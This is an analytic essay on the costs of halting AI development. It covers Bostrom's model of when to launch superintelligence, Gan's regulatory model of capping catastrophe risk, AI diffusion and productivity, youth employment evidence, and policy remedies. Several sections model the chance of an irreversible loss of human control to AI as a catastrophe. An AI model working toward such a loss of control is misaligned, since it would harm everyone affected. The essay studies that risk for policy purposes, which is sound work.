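At a 3% discount rate, the smaller risks hardly change the answer. People who discount the future that much are impatient for the better life that superintelligence would bring, even if they are in no danger of dying first. People who discount it less would wait much longer.

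People could have reason to delay the launch even before medicine improves. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years, because their risk of dying in that time would be lower than their current risk over ten years.

Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, since new medicines need trials and then have to reach billions of people. Better breast screening helps, but it comes nowhere near halving the death rate. He thinks a sudden change in the death rate around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse, perhaps because AI helps someone make a biological weapon or start a war. With a starting risk of 20%, a doubling of the death rate would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to about six and a half months.

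One critic in the online discussion complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely ageing research is to succeed without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because his main results treat that chance as close to zero. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow. He accepted that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and took this as another reason to pause as late as possible. A supporter of a halt could instead conclude that governments that stop AI development should put a great deal of money and existing AI into medicine.

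### Who loses by waiting

The best launch date for the whole world can be far from the best date for a particular person. If safety progress is 10% a year, the formula implies that someone in their eighties who can expect to live eight more years should want to launch as soon as the risk is below 54%, and that someone with one year to live should accept a risk of 90%.

A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is in the opposite position. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone a 20-year-old's risk of death, which this person already has. Waiting a year therefore doesn't make them more likely to die, while safety research makes the eventual launch less likely to kill them. An early launch would put them at greater risk for the sake of people who are ill. If they cared only about their own lifespan, they should want to wait until middle age, when their risk of death has started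 to climb and the launch risk has fallen to a few per cent.

Bostrom argues that poor and unhappy people also have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose and more to gain from a much richer world. Many ethicists give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. If governments did the same, they would launch sooner, since old, sick and poor people would count for more.

An opposing view is that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life, and that further years add little. This view would favour the young and support a longer wait. Bostrom thinks people find the view plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even under present conditions, old people value their lives highly. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for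 excellent health.

These conflicts are milder within families. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these two effects roughly cancel out.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs gains in wealth against the risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction, and must decide how long to keep it running. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer.

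To see why, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people now value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile until that ratio reaches ten, when 10% more consumption only just makes up for a 1% chance of losing everything. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio eventually reaches ten and they stop running the AI.

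If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they stop after about 40 years, having run a 33% risk of extinction. But if each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they stop after about four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%. Surveys of happiness at different incomes can't show which assumption is right, because nobody has ever been 50 times richer than people in rich countries are today.

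Jones found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also saves lives. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, and the choice becomes one of weighing possible deaths against lives saved. Together, Jones and Bostrom suggest that longer life is a far better reason than economic growth to take a risk with superintelligence. Growth alone is a weak reason to hurry, particularly if existing AI can provide much of it.

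### What a twelve-month delay could buy

Bostrom treats the speed of safety research as given. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator should do without knowing that speed. The paper models one AI lab from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering until AI dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

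The regulator in Gan's model promises two things. The risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling of about 1% a month, and no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake the lab. Gan's main plan for keeping both promises works like this:

1. The lab stops developing more capable AI and puts all its computing power into safety research.
2. Meanwhile it keeps adding chips. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much.
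3. It then develops new models at the original pace, but this now takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half.
4. It can spend the rest on more safety research.

Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. In that case, customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's central estimate, the lab can begin with a safety-only period of 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4%.

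For comparison with Bostrom, a one-year delay that cut the risk from 75% to 8% would reduce it about as quickly as in the bottom row of the table of waiting times. The delay would cause the deaths of at most 0.75% of the world's population, while the risk would fall by 67 percentage points. If losing control meant that everyone died, the delay would on average save nearly 90 times as many lives as it lost.

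But nobody has measured how well safety research works, so Gan's estimate of it also rests on the AI Futures Project's judgements. To keep the risk below the ceiling, the lab has to cut the danger from its final model by a factor of 57, which means halving it about six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet the limits on both risk and delay, and the regulator would have to accept more of one or the other.

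In this model, an idle pause could even add to the danger. Gan separates the danger of creating a more capable AI from the danger of having an existing one in use. While it lasts, a pause removes only the first danger. If the lab spends its year only serving customers, the existing AI has another year in which to do harm.

### Counting people who are not born yet

Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills about 8 billion people. An impersonal view also counts everyone who could live in the future, so extinction is worse because it prevents those lives too.

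Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a flourishing civilisation could last a billion years. Starting it one year late loses a billionth of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of its value, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

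This doesn't justify waiting 10 million years, because something else might destroy civilisation first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* gives the general rule that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks to humanity's survival.

Bostrom's formula can also account for future generations if the yearly chance that something other than AI ends civilisation replaces the personal death rate. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and that a safe superintelligence would remove it. The best time to launch is then when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9%. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait rises from 9 years to 38 for a starting risk of 50%, and from 8 months to 29 years for a starting risk of 20%. Counting future generations therefore favours waiting for decades over launching soon.

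Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. A commenter in the online discussion modelled a compromise in which people give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The additional wait would lower the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%, but in Bostrom's model about 22% of the people alive today would die during it.

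Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to a sociopath's outlook. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might not be here. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the view correct as a whole. He thinks it deserves some say, like one party in a parliament of moral theories, and that it is useful to work out what each party would want. He added that governments come closer to it than to the impersonal view, since they spend much more on people alive now than on protecting distant generations.

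Bostrom is right that governments favour the living, but his calculations imply that the end of a country is acceptable so long as its present citizens live well, and governments don't accept that. The impersonal view has an equally uncomfortable result, because the 62 million people who die each year hardly matter next to a billion years of future lives. A voter who gives real weight to both groups would want a delay between the lengths the two views imply. The exact length would depend on the weights, which no model can supply.

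### More than a lifespan, and less than knowledge

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that even people who ignore distant generations want more than a long life. They also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom answers that although love for children favours waiting, people also love their parents, which is a reason to hurry. He says that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis, which he hasn't written. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world, since most can't explain the devices they already use.

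The second answer is a large concession. If most living people want humanity to outlive them, that is one of their interests, and a calculation of what is best for existing people ought to include it.

The same gap appears in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A 50% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same in his model as the certainty that half of humanity dies, but only the second is sure to leave survivors who can have children and rebuild.

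The models also assume that death is the worst possible result. Some critics, much like Buterin, fear that a few people could use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently. Safety research that made AI more obedient would not reduce that risk, and might increase it. To include this risk, Bostrom would need a second probability that falls only if political institutions improve during the delay.

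All these calculations also depend on the starting risk, and informed people disagree widely about it. With Bostrom's original death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, someone who puts the risk at 5% should want to launch immediately, while someone who puts it at 95% should want to wait about 15 years. Someone who thinks those two estimates are equally likely should act as if the risk were 50% and wait about nine years, or nearly twenty with the real death rate.

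## How fast an economy can put AI to use

If governments halted frontier development tomorrow and today's AI models never improved, output would still grow for years as firms found more uses for these models and reorganised their work around them. Economists call this spread diffusion. Its speed largely determines how much a halt would reduce output, because a better model adds little to an economy that has barely begun to use the previous one.

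### Why electricity paid off late

Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that nearly every industry can use them but has to adapt them to its own work. The economic historian Paul David compared the two in *Computer and Dynamo* to explain why productivity grew slowly in the 1980s while computers were spreading quickly. He presented a short version to the American Economic Association in 1990.

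Factory layouts largely explain why electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, according to the history site HNN. Owners stacked the floors around the engine to keep the belts short. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old layout, which gained them almost nothing. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the overhead shafts, move into light single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work required, as Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains.

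A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like a factory owner who installed one big electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. But AI should spread faster than electricity did, because it arrives over the internet, doesn't require new buildings, and can help companies reorganise.

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. A firm of 100 people might move ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI. Its sales would fall by about a tenth while its wage bill stayed the same, so its measured productivity would fall too. If the ten had built a warehouse, statisticians would have counted it as investment, but they mostly don't count better procedures. When the new procedures later raise output, the statistics show no investment to account for the increase, and productivity growth looks faster than it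 is.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of the graph, which dips before it climbs. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official figure if the hidden investment that went with computers and software were counted. In the 2018 version, they found that AI's effect on the statistics was still small but growing.

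The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of flat productivity. But people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointment, since a technology that never raises productivity looks the same at first. Checking whether firms that reorganise do better than those that don't would distinguish the two cases.

### How far AI has spread

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, which raised the figure to about 18%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the latest figure at 25.0%, which is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Among computing and publishing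 firms, it is above 60%. If the overall share kept rising by seven points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI by the middle of 2030.

This count gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. When the Bureau weighted firms by number of employees, the figure rose from 18% to 32%, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports. Workers also use AI when their employer has no policy on it. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they put in.

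Most of this use is shallow. In a national survey in May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of those hours (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The savings are also concentrated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults, found that the 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved.

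Little of this has reached company profits. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and 80% of those who use AI in their jobs said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% said AI had a significant effect and attributed at least 5% of profits to it. Their organisations were more likely to have redesigned work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines.

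This is what the J-curve predicts, but it is weak evidence. Well-run companies may be better at both making money and redesigning work, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work. Workers may also spend some of the saved time on longer breaks or unnecessary reports.

### What trials have measured

Surveys of how much time AI saves rely on people guessing how long a task would have taken without it, and those guesses can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there's no reason to think people have become better at guessing.

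Larger studies found gains even with older models. One followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour with it. In another study, of nearly 5,000 programmers at three companies, those randomly chosen to receive a coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested how much more AI helps workers as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, either unaided or with one of 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and a good grade from an expert doubled the pay. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished sooner, and the average grade was 3.9 out of seven with AI, compared with 3.3 without it. Each year of model progress cut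 the time taken by about 8%.

Better models didn't improve the quality of what people produced with them, although the models' unaided work kept getting better. Merali concludes that users settle for work that is good enough. If so, some of the benefit of newer models is wasted. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gains were much smaller and could have been due to chance. But participants had only a simple chat window, and today's agents would probably do much better.

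Most jobs don't consist of short, self-contained tasks like these. The national survey implies a smaller time saving. If work that took 6.3% of hours with AI would have taken 8.5% without it, AI saved about 26% of the time on those tasks.

### From tasks to the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known pessimistic estimate of how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

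Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with about 20% of work, and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that, so it would affect 4.6% of all work. He estimated from early trials that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total saving on each task would be 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

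The table repeats the calculation with two sets of inputs for 2026, both based on judgement. They assume that agents can now help with much more of the work people do on computers, and that many more firms will find this profitable.

| | Acemoglu, 2024 | Cautious, 2026 | Generous, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could help with | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Part of it where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
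| Share of all work affected | 4.6% | 20% | 40% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | 14.4% | 27% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 2.9% | 11% |

The cautious column uses Acemoglu's 27% because it is close to the 26% that the national survey implies. Nearly all the difference between his result and the cautious one comes from how much work AI affects, which he probably underestimated. If workers turned all the time they already save, 2.2% of hours, into output, productivity would rise by about 1.2%, nearly twice the gain he expected by 2034.

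Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) comes closest to estimating what would happen if capabilities were frozen, because it assumes that models stay as they were in November 2025 while their use spreads across the whole American economy over ten years. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 1.4 hours, and Claude estimated that its help had saved about 80% of that time.

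Anthropic weighted tasks by the time and wages they account for, and calculated that output per hour would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. After a decade, it would be about 20% higher than without that extra growth. Total factor productivity would grow by an extra 1.1% a year, close to the figure in the generous column.

That is probably too high for the models it describes. The 80% leaves out time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. According to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic later cut the 1.8 points to about 1.0 to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong. But the estimate also leaves out any gains on tasks missing from the sample, and models have improved a lot in the year since. It seems reasonable to guess that existing AI will raise output per hour by 10–20% over a decade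 or more.

### When the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Acemoglu's formula works well for modest cost savings, but it can be misleading when AI makes some tasks almost free, because the remaining tasks then become bottlenecks. For example, a hospital where AI reads every scan and writes every letter still needs nurses.

Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, tasks are poor substitutes. If half of all work becomes *a* times as plentiful as today and the other half *b* times, output is

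1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

times today's level. Making the first half ten times as plentiful raises output by only 82%. Even if it becomes free and unlimited, so that 0.5/*a* falls to zero, output only doubles as long as the other half stays the same.

But the people who used to do the free half could move to the other half. If they all did, and were as good at it as the people already there, *b* would double and output would double again. The table shows what happens as AI takes over more of the work:

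| Work that becomes free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The large numbers show that most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of work. They are not forecasts, since land, energy and machines would run short long before output rose 10,000-fold. Existing AI is nowhere near automating almost all work. It does little for the many jobs that need manual labour, and its help with office work is uneven. Anthropic found that Claude saved about 95% of the time on compiling information from reports but only 20% on checking diagnostic images.

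### Growth that feeds on itself

Some economists expect AI to make growth explode. If machines could do every kind of work, an economy could build its own workforce. More output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output, and machine researchers would keep improving the machines' design. Each doubling of the economy could then take less time than the last.

The main objection is that research has bottlenecks too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews work on both sides, including a 2026 growth model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That condition would be hard to meet if AI capabilities were frozen. Engineers could still automate more tasks by building better robots and software around existing models, but they would eventually run out of tasks those models can do. A halt would probably prevent explosive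 growth. That would be a large loss to people who want such growth, though a relief to those who doubt that society could keep up with it.

Existing AI could still speed up research, but whether that would raise growth permanently depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology makes the next improvement 3% harder, and research effort grows by 4% a year. Technology then improves by about 1.3% a year. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, technology would advance faster for a while, but growth would gradually return to 1.3%, leaving technology about 26% better than it would otherwise have been. If ideas did not get harder to find, the same doubling would raise growth permanently.

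Frozen models could also do more research each year if people ran more copies. If total research effort grew by 12% a year instead of 4%, technology would improve by 4% a year for as long as that growth in effort lasted. The growth couldn't last forever, and a halt that also limited chip production would end it sooner. More copies wouldn't shorten a four-year drug trial either. Even so, a society that stopped AI development would have good reason to use much of its existing AI in laboratories.

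### What a halt would cost

Suppose each new year of models would have cut the time that half of all work takes by 8%, the rate Merali measured. That would add about 4% to potential output each year, but firms would realise it only gradually. The table shows how much lower output would be because of a halt, as a percentage of today's output, if firms took either 40 years or five to absorb each year's models at a steady pace:

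| Length of halt | Absorption takes 40 years | Absorption takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | 8% |
| 10 years | 4.5% | 28% |
| 20 years | 19% | 68% |

If firms take decades to absorb AI, a halt would sacrifice little at first because they would still be learning to use what they have. It might even help them, since firms are reluctant to spend two years redesigning a business around a model that will soon be obsolete. If absorption takes only a few years, the losses from a halt would mount quickly. But society might also need a halt more in that case, because without one, changes comparable to those electrification brought over a generation would arrive within a few years, leaving workers and governments much less time to adjust.

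The calculation leaves out the immediate cost of lost investment. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to Lichtenberg. Companies are doing much of that spending because they expect future models, and a sudden halt could cancel much of it. Because some of the hardware is imported, output would fall by less than the spending, but the drop could still cause a recession. A government that wanted a halt would do better to announce it early and let companies redirect their data centres to running existing models.

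AI in late 2026 seems to be spreading faster than electricity did, but firms have only just begun the reorganisation that produces the largest gains. A pause of a few years would therefore probably cost the economy fairly little once investment had adjusted. Slow absorption is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, because the lost gains would keep growing long after firms had made full use of the AI they had.

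## Jobs, incomes and ownership if AI stops short of superintelligence

A halt would not protect the jobs that existing AI can do. If today's models raise output per hour by 10–20% over a decade and customers buy no more than they do now, employers will need 9–17% fewer hours of work, equivalent to roughly 15 to 27 million jobs in the United States. Those losses would be spread over the decade, and Americans already leave or lose more than 60 million jobs a year. Customers usually buy more as they get richer, so new jobs would probably replace most of those lost, but they might pay less or suit different people.

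Ordinary office work is the most exposed to AI. Economists at HEC Paris and the French central bank count about 4.5 million French employees in the most exposed occupations, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff the most exposed of all. Nearly 63% of these 4.5 million employees are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees, according to Loupia (2026), *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*.

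### How AI changes wages

AI can replace workers, or it can make them more productive and so increase the demand for them. If it halves the time a bookkeeper spends on each client, a firm of ten bookkeepers could serve its clients with five. If the firm halved its prices and attracted twice as many clients, all ten would keep their jobs. If it attracted three times as many, it would have to hire five more.

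Both effects appear in French data. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI, but that employment fell where they used it for administrative processes.

Wages across the economy depend on how much valuable work is left for people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the economy as many small tasks, the simpler of which can be done by machines. Automating a task raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. At first the gain in value has the larger effect, but later the crowding does. Investment helps workers by making labor scarce relative to machines.

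In the business-as-usual scenario, firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year. If machines become able to do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario is the closest to a halt. AI automates a large share of work quickly, but people keep a long tail of tasks, perhaps for legal reasons. Wages collapse in this scenario too, because workers crowd into the remaining tasks before investment has caught up, and begin to recover around the ninth year.

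The model can also show what happens if automation stops at a given point. In the table, the starting wage is 100, and machines of all kinds already do 61% of tasks, as Korinek and Suh assume. The second column gives the wage if automation suddenly reaches a new level. The third gives the wage if automation then stays at that level while firms build all the machines worth building.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage before investment catches up | Wage afterwards | Machines needed, compared with the start |
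|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 83 | 157 | 2 times |
| 80% | 44 | 296 | 4.7 times |
| 90% | 36 | 978 | 19 times |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | No limit |

In this model, when machines can do 80% of tasks, output immediately rises by 31%, but wages fall by more than half and workers' share of income drops from about 66% to 22%. Once investment has caught up, wages are nearly three times their starting level. If machines can do everything, wages never recover, however much is invested, because an employer can always use another machine instead of a person. People whose only income was wages would therefore eventually be far better off under a halt that left them even a tenth of all tasks than under full automation.

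The numbers are not forecasts. Building 4.7 times as many machines would take decades at normal rates of saving, and many people would retire before wages recovered. The basic model also assumes that workers are identical and can switch to any task. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, people who can do only what a machine can do earn no more than it costs to use the machine, while a shrinking minority earns more and more. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, wages eventually fall, however long the tail of tasks left to humans.

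The worst period for wages could come after a halt, because firms would keep automating with existing models. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes the related point that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

With Korinek and Suh's settings, a government that cared only about wage growth would want about 9% of the remaining tasks automated each year, much faster than business as usual. In the 20-year scenario, it would not need to intervene until about year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of its potential output. Even workers do better in the model with paced automation than with a permanent freeze, because wages in a frozen economy stop growing once investment has caught up, unless some other technology improves. The model leaves out the danger of losing control of AI.

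### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths where AI could do the most and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in those two fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

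Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay barely changed. The declines were largest in occupations where people mainly have AI do the work for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it as an aid.

There are good reasons for doubt, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several themselves. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. This may be because graduates had other troubles, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or because AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, though the gap kept widening for more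 than three years after that boom had reversed. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data.

In France, Banque de France and HEC researchers studied permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% after November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That meant about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young people also left jobs less often, with contract endings falling by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues add in *Generative AI*, their post on the research, that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms.

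Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, based on labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from 2006 to August 2026. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 in the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people, the reverse of the American and French pattern. In coding-intensive jobs it fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

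Denmark has some of the best data on individual workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

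### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The French researchers found far fewer hires but no clear fall in total employment, so their study could support either an alarming or a reassuring headline. The main Danish comparison is between people who already had jobs, so it reveals little about people who never got one. It also ends in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long office tasks.

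The studies also differ in what they compare. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several that, like the American one, compare changes in employment across occupations with different exposure to AI. In these studies, anything else that affects employment in exposed occupations will look like an effect of AI. Studies that compare firms have a different weakness, because firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster. AI World reports on one such study, which used the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. At firms that adopted AI, junior hiring slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing.

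National conditions also affect hiring. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, says it is hard to separate AI's effect from those of American tariffs and swings in immigration. Those shocks could have reduced hiring in low-exposure jobs, which would hide an effect of AI. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden are losing ground in exposed fields while older workers gain, but that the overall fall in job advertisements is mainly due to a weak economy.

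AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in some office occupations, at least in the United States and France, without yet reducing total employment. Few firms have reorganised their work around AI, so existing models could still have a much larger effect.

A halt might help young people by giving firms more reason to train them. A firm that expects AI to replace its senior accountants within five years has little reason to train junior ones. If the firm believed a halt would last, it would know it would need senior accountants in 2040, and would have to start training them. But it might still leave the training to its competitors and hire the accountants afterwards.

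### Who receives the gains

Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, of which $60 is wages. AI halves the wage bill and the AI supplier charges $5, so the cost falls to $75. Customers get the $25 saving through lower prices if firms compete hard, and otherwise shareholders get it. Workers might get some if their skills are scarce or they have a strong union, and an AI supplier with no rivals could raise its fee and take most of the saving.

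So far, there is little sign that workers are gaining much from AI through higher wages. In the ADP data, base pay has little relation to AI exposure, though base pay excludes bonuses and shares. Some workers have gained in other ways, such as by finishing work early. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expect greater productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their selling prices. If the firms are right, their owners will keep much of the gain at first. They could be wrong about prices, since each firm may fail to foresee its competitors' price cuts.

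INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, reports a similar split in computer programming, where employment has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States while value added has risen. Value added is what a firm has left for wages and profits after paying its suppliers, so there is now more income per job, though workers don't necessarily receive the extra.

The effect of a halt on AI companies would depend on its design. If the law let competitors catch up with the best permitted model, many companies would soon sell similar products, prices would fall, and customers would receive most of the gain. If the law instead gave licences to only a few companies, it would protect their profits. Limits on chip production would also enrich whoever already owned chips. Korinek and Suh find that scarce computing power can earn very high returns until firms have built enough of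 it, and a limit would make those returns last longer.

### What governments could do

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants governments to begin by measuring job losses better. To slow those losses, he suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff, and training grants. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term support such as a basic income or universal capital accounts, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. He thinks governments should accept the inefficiencies of these policies, because AI would probably make up for them. He does not estimate how much the policies would cost.

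The table gives rough costs for the United States. All the sums are illustrative.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance covering half of lost pay for two years | $15,000 for someone whose pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 | People who move to a worse-paid job | Does nothing for people seeking a first job |
| Tax credit of $5,000 a year for each worker kept | Over $240,000 per job saved, in the example below | Existing staff | Mostly pays for jobs that were safe |
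| Retraining | Several thousand dollars per person | People who can change occupation | Needs employers who are hiring |
| A 32-hour week at the same weekly pay | Raises the cost of an hour's work by 25% | People in work | May not create jobs |
| Public capital accounts | 1% of GDP a year, about $330 billion | Everyone, eventually | Takes decades to build up |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for adults | About $3.2 trillion a year, or a tenth of GDP | Everyone, immediately | Needs large tax rises |

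Wage insurance has a promising record. An American programme for workers who lost their jobs because of trade paid those aged 50 or older half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the programme paid for itself. Amodei describes a version that covers the whole difference, but workers would then have no financial reason to prefer a $45,000 job to a $30,000 one while the payments lasted.

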